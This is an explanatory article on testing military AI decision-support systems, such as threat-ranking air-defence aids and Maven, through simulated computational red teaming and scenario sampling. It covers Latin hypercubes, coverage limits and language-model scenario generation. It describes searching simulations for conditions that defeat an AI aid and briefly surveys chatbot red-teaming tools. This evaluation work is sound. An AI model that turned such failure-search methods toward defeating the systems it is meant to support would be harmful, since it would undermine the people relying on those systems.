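# Computational red teaming and massive scenario generation for testing military AI decision-support systems

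## What a military AI decision-support system is and how it is tested in simulation

Computational red teaming and massive scenario generation are methods of testing software in simulation. In massive scenario generation, a computer produces a very large, varied set of simulated situations, which analysts study as a whole. In computational red teaming, a program searches a simulation for situations or enemy behaviour that defeat the software. Both methods are useful to armed forces, which have begun to rely on AI to rank threats, propose targets and draft plans. Real combat offers few chances to find out when that AI goes wrong, and those chances cannot be repeated.

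A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed mostly American products and sorted their tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. They excluded software that physically controls a weapon, such as software that guides a missile in its last seconds of flight. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), decision-support systems date from the 1970s and at first used complex decision trees, while the AI versions learn patterns from large amounts of data.

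### The parts of a decision-support system

The usual parts of a decision-support system are easiest to see in air defence, because the data pass through them in a fixed order within seconds. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes that order for ground-based air defence.

The system first detects and classifies objects, identifying a radar return as an aircraft, for example, or a patch of drone video as a truck. Data fusion then merges reports from several sensors into a single track, a running estimate of where an object is, how it moves and what it is. Errors at this stage affect later ones. Roux and van Vuuren warn that a poor fusion method leads to poor proposals, and they cite the observation that a badly chosen method can make a system perform worse than its worst single sensor.

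Threat ranking orders the tracks by danger, based on capability and intent. Capability is easier to judge because it depends on the size of the formation, its weapons and its distance from the defended site. Intent has to be inferred from speed, heading, altitude, radar emissions and signs of evasion, and Roux and van Vuuren call this judgement very subjective. Many air-defence aids then propose a weapon for each threat. Some work down the list and give each threat the best available weapon, so a mistake in the ranking directly affects which weapons are assigned. Others assign all the weapons at once.

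In slower operations, the system may generate courses of action, which are candidate plans for a commander. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) distinguishes planning aids that apply written doctrine as rules, models that learn the whole task from data, and analytical frameworks that use AI. Rules are easy to inspect, which matters to a staff that has to defend its plan. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) contrasts two American systems. TITAN is a ground station that gathers and displays battlefield data, so it affects what a commander sees. Thunderforge is a project to bring AI agents into military planning, where they affect which options the commander considers.

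The last component is the interface to the human operator. It can push information to operators as it arrives, which may overload them, or wait until they ask, in which case they may never ask for an important item. The system under test can be all of these components or just one.

### Maven and the case for testing

The largest current example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-based command-and-control software. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to identify objects in drone video. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, were using it for intelligence and operations data by September 2026.

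Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of War, described Maven's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, to Congress on 14 May 2026. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks" and with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East command's area fell from weeks to hours, and that Maven has over 50,000 users. Stanley's office runs Maven, and he does not define the start or end of either interval. He writes that "the question now is not whether it works", but his figures cover only volume and speed, and he gives no error rate or test result.

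There is little independent evidence on Maven's accuracy. The Department's inspector general has evaluated one agency's integration of Maven, but the report is classified. The public entry for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* shows only that it made one recommendation, which remains open. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Even if deaths rose after Maven was introduced, that would not by itself show that Maven caused the rise, because the campaigns also differed.

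Speed also bears on the word "formally" in the definition. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. The higher figure works out to one target every seventeen seconds over a full day, though many people share the work. Manson describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. If the human check is weak, it matters more to know beforehand when the system's recommendations are likely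 to be wrong.

Waiting for results from the field would be a poor way to learn this even if no lives were at stake. After an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites mostly unnamed sources who blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and leaving the school out of the targeting database. Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute. In a simulation, the tester knows the true situation from the start, because the simulator created it, and can trace an error to the part that made it. Simulation also supplies combat data, which are scarce according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, though the same scarcity makes it hard to check the simulator.

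Older ways of certifying equipment do not fill the gap. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a programme may declare an AI component ready because it works with the rest of the system, even though risks in the algorithm remain unresolved. The systems are also changing. In June 2026 the Department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that both established and newer test methods rely on assumptions about system behaviour that, by design, hold less well for such agents.

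### The notation

A simulator is a program that plays a situation out and reports the result. Let S be the system under test and x a scenario: the forces, terrain, weather, available information and opponent's behaviour, as far as the tester sets them. The scenario space X is the set of all scenarios that a given description and simulator can produce. Random events w, such as a single sensor error or a missile that misses, complete the scenario. The simulator M then returns an outcome y:

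y = M(S, x, w)

When S, x and w are all fixed, every run gives the same result, so a tester can replay a failure. If S behaves randomly, as a language model usually does, w also includes its random draws.

A performance measure g(y) turns the outcome into one number, scaled here so that larger is worse. Before the test, the tester fixes a threshold c of unacceptable performance. The set of failures is

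F = {(x, w) : g(M(S, x, w)) > c}

Fixing c in advance matters because a tester who chooses it afterwards can make F as large or as small as is convenient. Since w varies, few scenarios always pass or always fail. Each has a failure probability p(x), which is the chance over the random events that g(y) exceeds c. The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) across X, weighted by how likely each scenario is. A search that finds a thousand failures proves that F is not empty, but the count alone can't be used to work out how often the system would fail in use.

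An opponent model, the rules or program that decide what the simulated enemy does, may be part of M and stay the same from run to run, or the enemy's choices may be part of x, where a search can change them. In either case, the results are only as reliable as M. Validation means establishing how closely a simulator matches the real world for a stated use. Probasco and colleagues cite research reporting that analysts have adequately validated few tactical or operational models that represent more than physics.

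### An invented air-defence aid

In an invented example of this notation, an air-defence aid receives tracks and ranks them by danger, and an operator uses the ranking to decide what to engage. Eight numbers describe each scenario.

| Number | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Hostile tracks, decoys included | 4 to 60 |
| x₂ | Share of the hostile tracks that are decoys | 0 to 0.8 |
| x₃ | Sensor noise, as typical position error | 10 to 500 metres |
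| x₄ | Communications delay | 0 to 20 seconds |
| x₅ | Civil aircraft in the area | 0 to 30 |
| x₆ | Weather | 0 (clear) to 1 (severe) |
| x₇ | Interceptors left | 0 to 40 |
| x₈ | Timing, as the interval between first and last arrival | 0 to 600 seconds |

The random events w settle the rest: which tracks are the decoys, where each one comes from, the error in each measurement. The most dangerous track is the one that would do the most damage if nobody stopped it, and the simulator can work that out by letting the raid run unopposed. The performance measure g(y) is the place of this track in the aid's ranking, and c is 3. The aid therefore fails when the most dangerous track is not among its top three. (The range of x₁ starts at four because three tracks in an otherwise empty sky would all make the top three.)

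Suppose scenario x is a raid of 24 hostile tracks, half of them decoys, with six airliners nearby and a delay of eight seconds. In one run, the aid ranks a low-flying cruise missile sixth, behind five fast decoys, and fails. In the next run, with the same x but a different random draw w, it ranks the missile second and passes. If 140 of 1,000 such runs fail, the estimated failure probability p(x) is about 0.14, give or take two percentage points. This measure is deliberately crude, as it treats first and third place alike and ignores what the operator does next.

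Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026) used a similar set-up in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, generating raids of 20 threats, from small drones to one ballistic missile, against 15 defensive weapons. They compared the traditional rule of engaging the closest threat first with a weighted score of interception probability, remaining time and cost. They ran each of three weightings 150 times, drawing new speeds, ranges and hit probabilities from fixed intervals for each run. The expected number of threats destroyed per raid rose from 5.91 under the closest-first rule to 6.54 under the balanced weighting. Starý and colleagues state that they checked the simulation for logical and computational correctness but did not validate it against firing data. Its threats fly straight at constant speed, and each weapon fires once. These averages show which rule does better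 over a set of runs, but testers searching for failures would need to find the raids in which the better rule still does badly.

The choice of the eight numbers limits which mistakes a search can find. The invented X contains civil aircraft but no friendly fighters, so a program would never find a case in which a friendly fighter was shot down by mistake, however long it searched. Such a mistake happened in March 2026, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes US Central Command, which attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. Neither account mentions an AI aid.

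### What sets computational red teaming apart

Red teaming in general means deliberately taking an opponent's part to expose weaknesses in a plan or system. The "red" comes from Kriegsspiel, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The term now also covers activities that have little in common with searching through a simulation.

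Human red teams in military planning mainly question assumptions. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) recounts Gerber's time on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, when the team disputed the command's assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that the Assad government in Syria would soon fall. A program that varies the eight numbers of the air-defence aid could not raise such objections, because it takes the description of the problem as given.

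Wargaming resembles computational red teaming. It tests a plan against an adversary's possible actions, usually with people playing the sides. Gerber points out that a plan can do well in a wargame and still rest on a false assumption, and computational red teaming has the same weakness. Its advantage is that a program can repeat a raid thousands of times and change one condition at a time. Human players, however, can improvise a move that nobody wrote into the simulator.

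An attack on a single machine-learning model has the narrower aim of making that model misread an altered input, such as an image. If an attacker gets the aid's classifier to label a cruise missile as a decoy, the aid may still rank the missile second because of its speed and heading. The attack would then have succeeded without causing the aid to fail. Majumdar and colleagues criticise current AI red teaming for concentrating on models and neglecting how they interact with users and surroundings. A simulation can include some of those interactions, but it is still narrower than the system-level red teaming they propose, which begins by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

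In the AI industry, "red teaming" now mostly means prompting a chatbot or other generative model to elicit harmful output. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming resources and related tools found that most evaluation tools run predetermined prompts through a fixed process, and that some report an attack success rate, the proportion of tests that the system failed. More than half of the evaluation tools use another AI model to judge the answers, and their documentation didn't guarantee that the judge was reliable. These tests are useful when a decision-support system contains a language model, but they score the text of its answers, while computational red teaming bases the score on y, what happened in the simulated operation after the system gave its advice.

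## How very large sets of scenarios are generated by sampling

Once testers have described a scenario space, they have to decide which of its scenarios to run. Five of the eight numbers in the invented air-defence example can take any value in their range, so there are more possible raids than any computer could simulate. Testers can therefore run only a sample, and the value of the test depends on how they choose it.

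### Exploratory modelling

The reasoning behind large samples comes from policy analysis. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes two uses of computer models that people often confuse. In the first, analysts combine their knowledge in a single model to predict what a system will do. This suits problems such as an interceptor's flight, where the physics is familiar and test firings can check the prediction. In the second, which Bankes named exploratory modelling, analysts run a model under many plausible combinations of assumptions to help them reason about a system in which a great deal is uncertain. They look for conclusions that hold across all the combinations, or for the point at which a conclusion stops holding.

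Suppose the air-defence staff's best estimate is that 30% of the tracks in an enemy raid will be decoys. A predictive study would fix the share at 30% and report how well the aid ranks threats at that level. An exploratory study would vary the share from 0 to 80%, and might find that the ranking stays accurate up to about 55% and then gets much worse. The staff could use that finding without knowing the true share, because they would only have to judge whether the enemy could exceed 55%.

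Military questions shaped the idea from early on. Bankes wrote its forerunner, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), for the research organisation RAND, with sponsorship from the US Army. Bennett, Bankes and Brooks (1997) later applied the approach to the weapon mix problem, the question of how many weapons of each type a force should have.

There are infinitely many possible assumptions, but analysts can run only a finite number of cases. *Validation of exploratory modeling* therefore treats the choice of a finite sample as the central problem of the method, and proposes validating the research strategy instead of the model. A reviewer would examine the set of models under study, how the analysts sampled from it, and the logic that leads from the results to the conclusions. This standard is sensible where nobody can validate the model itself, but even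 a faultless sampling strategy will not expose a mistake that every model in the set shares, such as the same wrong treatment of radar clutter.

### Massive scenario generation at RAND

Davis, Bankes and Egner took the idea further in RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007), prepared for the Office of the US Secretary of Defense. Their subject was strategic planning by people, with no AI system under test. They wanted to combine the strengths of human imagination with those of computer models, and they judged each way of generating scenarios on four metrics:

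- whether it can work without a good initial model
- the dimensionality of the space, meaning how many separate conditions can vary
- how thoroughly it explores that space
- the quality of the knowledge that results

The air-defence example does poorly on the first of these metrics because running a raid requires a simulator. Its dimensionality is eight. The metrics also conflict, because a fixed number of runs explores a space less thoroughly as the number of conditions grows.

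The RAND team then ran two contrasting experiments. One began with a reasonable but untested analytical model. Such a model is convenient because its formulas already specify the inputs and how they combine, so a computer can start varying the inputs immediately. But the formulas also limit the results to what the modeller had in mind.

The other experiment started from a list of conditions rather than an analytical model. The team drew up the list from one analyst's thinking and a group brainstorm, choosing conditions that might characterise the situation and distinguish one version of it from another. Even twenty conditions, each either present or absent, give 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. A computer can generate these combinations, but it cannot work out how each would end until somebody supplies a rule for what happens next.

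Nobody can read a million scenarios, so the team spent much of its effort making sense of the output. They tried linear sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much the result changes when one input changes, and a more general version that grouped inputs as analysts suggested. They also tried filters from data mining and machine learning, and "motivated metamodeling", in which analysts use their understanding of the problem to choose the form of a simple formula and then fit it to the output.

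The team called its work preliminary and added that "much development is needed". It concluded that massive scenario generation has the potential to widen the range of developments that planners recognise as possible, show how such developments might come about, and identify issues worth testing in games or watching for in the world. Planners who trained with it should also become better at handling situations other than the "best estimate". These benefits all concern planners' understanding. A software tester has the narrower aim of finding a set of scenarios varied enough to include those in which the system fails, and the sampling method matters a great deal for that.

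### Data farming, from the Marine Corps to NATO

While RAND worked on strategy, the US Marine Corps applied similar thinking to small battles. Its Project Albert, which began in the late 1990s, developed data farming, which means running a simple simulation many thousands of times while varying its inputs according to a plan, then analysing the results. The simulations, called distillations, included only the details of combat that a particular question needed. In a typical distillation, each soldier or vehicle is a dot that follows a few rules, such as moving towards an objective or keeping away from a stronger enemy. Such a program runs fast enough for analysts to repeat it on a large scale.

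*Better Designs for High-Dimensional Explorations of Distillations* (Lucas, Sanchez and colleagues, 2002) gives examples of the questions the Marines had in mind, such as whether a commander should attack now or wait three hours for an expected reconnaissance report, and when command should be centralised. The answers depend on many uncertain quantities at once, so a study that changes one at a time can easily mislead.

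The farming metaphor refers to the planning. Sanchez, McDonald and Upton (2022), in *Advancing the Application of Design of Experiments to Synthetic Theater Operations Research*, compare the analyst to a farmer who cultivates land for the greatest yield, with information as the crop. They warn of three mistakes. The first is basing advice on only a few runs. The second is varying two inputs together, so that nobody can tell which of them caused the result. If every simulated raid with many decoys also has heavy sensor noise, either could have caused the failures. The third is using a design that misses an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, a long communications delay might do no harm when missiles arrive over ten minutes but be disastrous when they all arrive within one minute.

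Large models make the planning harder. Sanchez and colleagues worked with STORM, a campaign simulation that the US Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force use to compare investments. One simulated campaign may last months and include scores of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Analysts need a lot of time to create, test and approve the inputs for a single case, so studies include few cases, however fast the computers are. Very large sets of scenarios therefore come mostly from simple simulators.

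NATO took up data farming through a series of research groups. MSG-088 codified the method, MSG-124 adapted it to support military decisions, and MSG-155 built web services so that analysts could run data farming experiments without assembling the software themselves. Their successor, MSG-186, is trying to automate the process. *Operational Planning Decision Support using Multi-Dimensional Data Farming* (Åkesson, Amyot-Bourgeois et al.) describes MSG-186's trial at CWIX 2024, a NATO exercise that tests whether allied systems can work together.

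In the trial scenario, an enemy sends migrants across a border to draw forces away from a wider war. A simple simulation of the Project Albert type modelled attempts to intercept them with patrols, drones and fences. After the staff had planned for migrants on foot, they learned that the enemy would supply bicycles with thick tyres. A Finnish planner passed this information to a German analysis cell, a Canadian cell changed the model, and the German cell reran the experiment to find a better allocation of patrols and sensors.

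Åkesson and colleagues compared a fixed sample of 200 runs with smaller samples that a program then extended, choosing each new run based on earlier results. The fixed sample took 141 minutes, and its best run intercepted 13 of 32 migrants. Fifty fixed runs followed by fifty chosen ones took 85 minutes, and the best run intercepted 15 of 28. They conclude that the automated process was faster and found a better allocation. It clearly saved time, but the evidence that it found a better allocation is weaker. Their main measure is the average number of interceptions across all the runs in a sample, which rose from 1.82 to 6.76 in the hundred-run case. That average tends to rise whenever a program concentrates its later runs on settings that already look good. They also report only one result for each arrangement, and a sample of 50 plus 30 runs scored well below a sample of 20 plus 30, which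 suggests that chance had a large effect.

In both the Marine Corps and NATO work, analysts looked for good plans and the factors that matter in battle. Testing a decision-support system requires the same tools, but analysts use them to study the AI aid itself. They place it in the simulator, keep its settings fixed, and vary the conditions it has to handle.

### Grids, random samples and Latin hypercubes

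The most obvious way to sample a scenario space is a full grid, which statisticians call a full factorial design. The tester divides the range of each parameter into ten levels and runs every combination. For the air-defence aid, that gives

10⁸ = 100,000,000 combinations.

At one second per run, the grid would take one processor 100 million seconds, or a little over three years. A thousand processors would finish it in 28 hours, so the number of combinations alone does not make the grid impractical. But estimating a failure probability takes many runs of each combination, and with 1,000 repeats the thousand processors would also need over three years. The NATO simulation was slower, averaging about 42 seconds per run. At that speed, one machine would need more than 130 years to run 100 million combinations once.

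Each additional parameter at ten levels multiplies the number of runs by ten. Sanchez and colleagues call this growth by its usual name, the curse of dimensionality. Using only two levels for each parameter reduces the air-defence grid to 256 runs, or just over four minutes of computing, but the grid then contains only extreme values and would miss a weakness that appears at a moderate delay. A grid also wastes runs when some parameters turn out not to matter. If weather has no effect on the aid, the ten-level grid repeats every combination of the other seven parameters ten times, and the variation in weather adds no information.

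Random sampling avoids the multiplication of runs that comes from testing every combination of values. For each run, the computer draws a value for each parameter independently, anywhere in its range. Testers choose the number of runs to suit their budget and can stop or continue whenever they like. The drawback is that the values may be spread unevenly. With ten runs, each tenth of a parameter's range has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of receiving no values. With 1,000 runs, each tenth receives about 100 on average, and counts between roughly 80 and 120 are normal.

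Latin hypercube sampling removes this unevenness from each parameter taken separately. To draw a sample of N runs, the computer:

1. divides the range of every parameter into N slices of equal width;
2. shuffles the slices of each parameter into a random order, separately from the others;
3. builds run 1 from the first slice on each shuffled list, run 2 from the second slice on each, and so on;
4. picks a random value inside each slice.

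For example, a sample of five runs divides communications delay into five four-second slices and timing into five 120-second slices. If the shuffled orders are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 for delay and 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 for timing, run 1 has a delay between 8 and 12 seconds and arrivals spread over 120 to 240 seconds. Run 2 has a delay under four seconds and arrivals spread over 480 to 600 seconds. The five runs use every slice of both parameters exactly once but cover only five of the 25 combinations.

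With 1,000 runs and eight parameters, a Latin hypercube places exactly 100 runs in each tenth of every parameter's range. The runs test the aid at 1,000 different sensor-noise values, compared with ten in the grid. This makes the Latin hypercube a very efficient way to estimate an average, as long as each parameter's effect depends little on the values of the others.

Shuffling can still produce the confusion of causes that Sanchez and colleagues warn about. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and in a sample of 26 runs about one pair would have a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 by chance. Designers therefore look for arrangements with very little correlation. One ready-made design, from a family called nearly orthogonal Latin hypercubes, handles up to 29 parameters in 257 runs, while a grid with just two levels per parameter would need more than 536 million. These designs work best for quantities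 that vary continuously. Rounding to whole numbers, which the air-defence example would need for its aircraft and interceptors, can bring the correlations back, so Sanchez and colleagues use a related design for mixed types of parameter. In general, they advise that using any good design matters more than using a particular one.

The description of the space should exclude combinations that make no sense. If the air-defence example had counted decoys separately, the computer could have drawn a raid of ten hostile tracks with forty decoys among them. Expressing decoys as a share of the hostile tracks prevents that.

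A tester also has to choose the size of a Latin hypercube sample in advance, because the width of the slices depends on N. Simply adding a few more runs later makes the sample less even. *Extension of Latin Hypercube Samples with Correlated Variables* (Sallaberry, Helton and Hora, 2006) gives a procedure for doubling a sample while keeping all its original runs. The procedure cuts every slice in half. Each old run occupies one half, and the new runs go into the empty halves. The tester can therefore start with 1,000 runs, look at the results and then add another 1,000.

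Testers who want to compare two versions of the aid should run both on the same raids, with the same random events, so that neither version looks better merely because it drew easier raids. Sanchez and colleagues describe this as crossing two designs, one for the choices the user controls and one for the conditions the user doesn't. Testing two versions on 1,000 raids takes 2,000 runs.

### Why the number of runs is not coverage

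Each run falls in only one of the 100 million cells of the ten-level grid, so a sample of 1,000 runs reaches at most 0.001% of them, even if it covers every range evenly. A million runs would reach at most 1%.

Whether this matters depends on how the system fails. If performance changes gradually across the space, each run is evidence about similar scenarios, and a sparse sample may be enough to show where the system performs well or badly. If the system fails in a small region and performance drops abruptly at its boundary, runs outside that region do not reveal the failure. Learned classifiers and fixed cut-offs in a ranking rule can both cause abrupt drops, so testers cannot assume that performance changes gradually.

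Suppose the air-defence aid fails only when three things happen together: at least 72% of the hostile tracks are decoys, the communications delay is at least 18 seconds, and all the tracks arrive within one minute. Each condition takes up one tenth of its parameter's range. The pocket therefore occupies 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the space, or one part in a thousand. On average, one run in a sample of 1,000 will land there, but the chance that none does is

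(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such samples would miss the weakness. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of conditions, with each condition again confined to one tenth of its range.

| Conditions that must coincide | Share of the space | Chance that 1,000 random runs miss it | Random runs for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | practically zero | 29 |
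| 2 | 1% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | about 300 million |

The last row has three times as many runs as the grid has cells, because random runs often fall in a cell that an earlier run already covered.

A Latin hypercube of 1,000 runs hardly improves the result. It guarantees 100 runs with a long delay, 100 with many decoys and 100 with nearly simultaneous arrivals, but the values are shuffled, so chance determines whether any run has all three. The probability that none does falls only from about 36.8% to 36.3%. The eight parameters form 56 groups of three, each with 1,000 combinations of tenths, for a total of 56,000 possible pockets of this size. The Latin hypercube leaves about 20,000 of them empty.

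Testers can do better by choosing the runs deliberately rather than at random. For eight parameters at ten levels each, a known method produces a set of 1,331 runs that includes every three-way combination at least once. Any such set needs at least 1,000 runs, and covering every four-way combination needs at least 10,000. A run can also reach a pocket without revealing it. If the aid fails in only 14% of the runs inside the three-condition pocket, the chance that 1,000 random runs show no failure rises from 37% to about 87%.

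A pocket that fills a small share of the space can still pose a large risk. Sampling evenly across each range treats every decoy share and arrival pattern as equally likely, but the enemy chooses both. A competent attacker would try to make most of the raid decoys and have everything arrive at once, which would meet two of the pocket's three conditions. Even sampling also distorts failure rates. If an aid fails only in the most severe tenth of the weather range, it could fail in up to 10% of an even sample, but in no more than 1% of real raids if such weather occurs on one day in a hundred. When testers know how often conditions occur, they can weight the runs or make the slices equal in probability. They seldom know how likely an opponent's choices are, which is one reason to search for failures with a program that learns from each run.

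### Conditions missing from the description

Sampling more scenarios cannot produce a condition that the description of the space leaves out, such as the friendly fighters missing from the air-defence example. The simulator's code can also hold some conditions constant, and these are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the list of eight numbers. If every simulated missile flies straight, for instance, the test cannot show how the system handles missiles that turn.

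Sanchez and colleagues' work on STORM distinguishes changes to a quantity, which an analyst can make fairly easily, from changes to an operational policy or command plan, which take a great deal of time and computing. A test team with a deadline will naturally vary the quantities. The resulting set may hold a million scenarios that differ in noise, delay and numbers, but the enemy follows the same plan in all of them.

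RAND's experiment with a list of conditions is a partial answer, because it started with what could matter, not with what a model can represent. For the air-defence aid, a group of operators, pilots and engineers might list friendly fighters returning low on fuel, an airliner whose transponder has failed, a neighbouring battery tracking the same raid under different numbers, or an enemy who sends a first wave only to learn how the defence reacts. Some of these would never occur to a programmer working from the simulator's input file. Language models can now propose conditions too.

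Testers who sample can include many conditions despite the curse of dimensionality. A ninth and tenth parameter would increase the grid from 100 million cells to 10 billion, but they would not change the odds of finding the pocket of decoys, delay and timing. That pocket would still occupy one thousandth of the space, and 1,000 random runs would still have a 37% chance of missing it.

Most of the work is in making the simulator represent each item. Friendly fighters need flight paths, transponders and rules for when the defence may fire near them. They also need a new performance measure, because the current one depends only on where the aid ranks the most dangerous track. The aid could rank a friendly fighter first and the real missile second and still pass. If a team added the fighters without changing the measure, it would simulate thousands of cases in which the aid mistakenly endangered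 friendly pilots and record them all as successes.

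## Scenarios and simulated opponents produced by language models

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It can fill in details that a scenario's description leaves out, whereas a sampling program can vary only the conditions already written there. Given a paragraph about a dawn raid on a port while airliners are still landing, a language model can suggest what the enemy would send, where a neighbouring battery stands and which radio link fails. It can also play the enemy while the simulation runs. Researchers have tried both uses, mainly for training and planning, and usually on very few cases.

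### From a written brief to a runnable file

To run a scenario described in prose, a simulator needs a file that gives every unit a type, a position, weapons and orders in the exact format the simulator requires. Language models tend to make mistakes when they write the whole file at once, so developers split the task into separate steps for retrieving the facts, filling in the simulator's format and checking the result.

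*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) divides scenario writing into the steps human writers already follow. At the US Army University, a small team starts from what students should practise, such as crossing a river. The team then chooses the friendly units, the enemy force, suitable terrain and a "road to war" (the fictional events that led to the fight) before writing the orders. The paper turns this sequence into a graph of information blocks and their dependencies. The model produces some blocks alone, drafts others for an expert to verify, and only offers options to a human author for the most creative ones.

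One language model, the orchestrator, manages the work. It alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, usually sending a question to a helper. Each helper is a language model that looks up answers in one set of documents, such as the list of unit tasks. If an answer looks inconsistent, the orchestrator can query the helper again.

When the team described the map in words, the models confused directions and misread layouts, and full map images contained too much irrelevant detail. The team built a helper that draws only the relevant units, obstacles and routes. It also divides each route into waypoints, so that the orchestrator can estimate where a division will be on, for example, the third day of a five-day march.

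Hans and colleagues demonstrated the method with GPT-4o on one existing scenario, an offensive called Pacific Pugilist. They generated two of its blocks, the unit positions over time and the part of the operations order that describes movement. They print the generated order beside a human expert's but give no scores. The generated text sounds like a real order, but it describes a different operation. In the expert's version, the division making the main attack has to cross a water obstacle before it can seize two objectives. In the generated version, the same division moves towards the same objectives, with no mention of the crossing. Both versions are prose written for officers, so somebody would still have to convert them into simulator input.

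In *Generative AI Models, Agents and Tools for Multimodal Training Scenario Generation*, Dupree, Volkova and colleagues (2025) worked on that last step for US Air Force pilot training. Their system, ForceGen, retrieves material from 11,237 briefings, spreadsheets and other documents. When they gave a model large scenario files directly, it invented fields and produced malformed code. They now split each file at natural boundaries, so that an F-16 stays with its weapons, and give the model the relevant piece as a pattern to copy. A schema check then confirms that the new file has the structure the simulator requires.

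The cutting method was tested on 11 files, six of them from real operations. It found every boundary but was less reliable at separating the content that matters in a real file from boilerplate. The only example of generation shown is an air and sea fight over the Bay of Biscay, in a simplified format that no real simulator uses. The prompt already listed every aircraft and ship with its coordinates and weapons, so the model did more transcribing than inventing.

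Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios*, describe a more complete chain for army tactical scenarios:

1. The language model calls a program that divides the written scenario into modules by meaning.
2. Several agents extract the units, positions and other elements from the modules and store them in a knowledge graph, a network of items and the relations between them.
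3. A search program matches these data to ready-made templates for segments of a scenario.
4. The system fills the segments in parallel, and the model joins them into a complete scenario.

Their abstract reports clear gains over other methods in efficiency and in the accuracy of the extracted elements on "a specific test set", but it gives neither the scores nor the size of the test set. Templates make the simulator much more likely to accept the file, but they also limit what the file can contain. If no template covers a friendly fighter returning low on fuel, the system has to leave the fighter out or force it into a template meant for something else.

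### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

In May 2025, Xi'an Technological University publicised a system built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek. The system reportedly did in 48 seconds what takes human planners 48 hours, but accounts differ on what the task was. Reuters' *China’s next-generation weapons* says the researchers claimed to "assess" 10,000 scenarios, each with different terrain and force deployments, though Reuters could not verify this. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025) says the AI can "reconstruct 10,000 possibilities". Defense Mirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) uses both "generated" and "simulate". Writing a scenario, varying one and running one take very different amounts of computing, so the reported speed is a clue to which of these the system did.

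Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds is one every 4.8 milliseconds. Dupree and colleagues report the length of their scenario files in tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models write in. The table uses those lengths to estimate the work involved, assuming that a model writes 100 tokens a second in each stream of text, a plausible speed for a large model.

| | Simple synthetic file | Real training file |
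|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one scenario | 1,423 | 52,453 |
| Tokens in 10,000 scenarios | 14.2 million | 525 million |
| Tokens per second to finish in 48 seconds | 296,000 | 10.9 million |
| Streams running at once | about 3,000 | about 109,000 |

At the assumed speed, a stream produces about half a token in 4.8 milliseconds. A large data centre could run 3,000 streams at once, so the claim is possible for very simple scenarios. One stream would need almost nine minutes to write a realistic file, close to the ten minutes per scenario that Dupree and colleagues project for their system. To finish 10,000 such files in 48 seconds, the Xi'an team would have had to split each one among about eleven streams and generate them all at once.

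The figure of 10,000 is easy to explain if the scenarios are variations of a template, because an ordinary computer can put eight new numbers into a finished air-defence scenario in well under a millisecond. Most likely, then, the language model helped to build a small number of templates and a conventional program varied them. That would be useful, but it would be the kind of sampling described in the previous section, and the 10,000 would not be a count of the different situations the language model had devised.

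The figure for human planners supports the same conclusion. Producing 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would leave about 17 seconds for each, which is too little time for a staff to write a new one. GMT8 Press says that a traditional commander "takes 48 hours to arrange", which may refer to a single scenario. If so, the claim compares one human-made scenario with 10,000 machine-generated variations.

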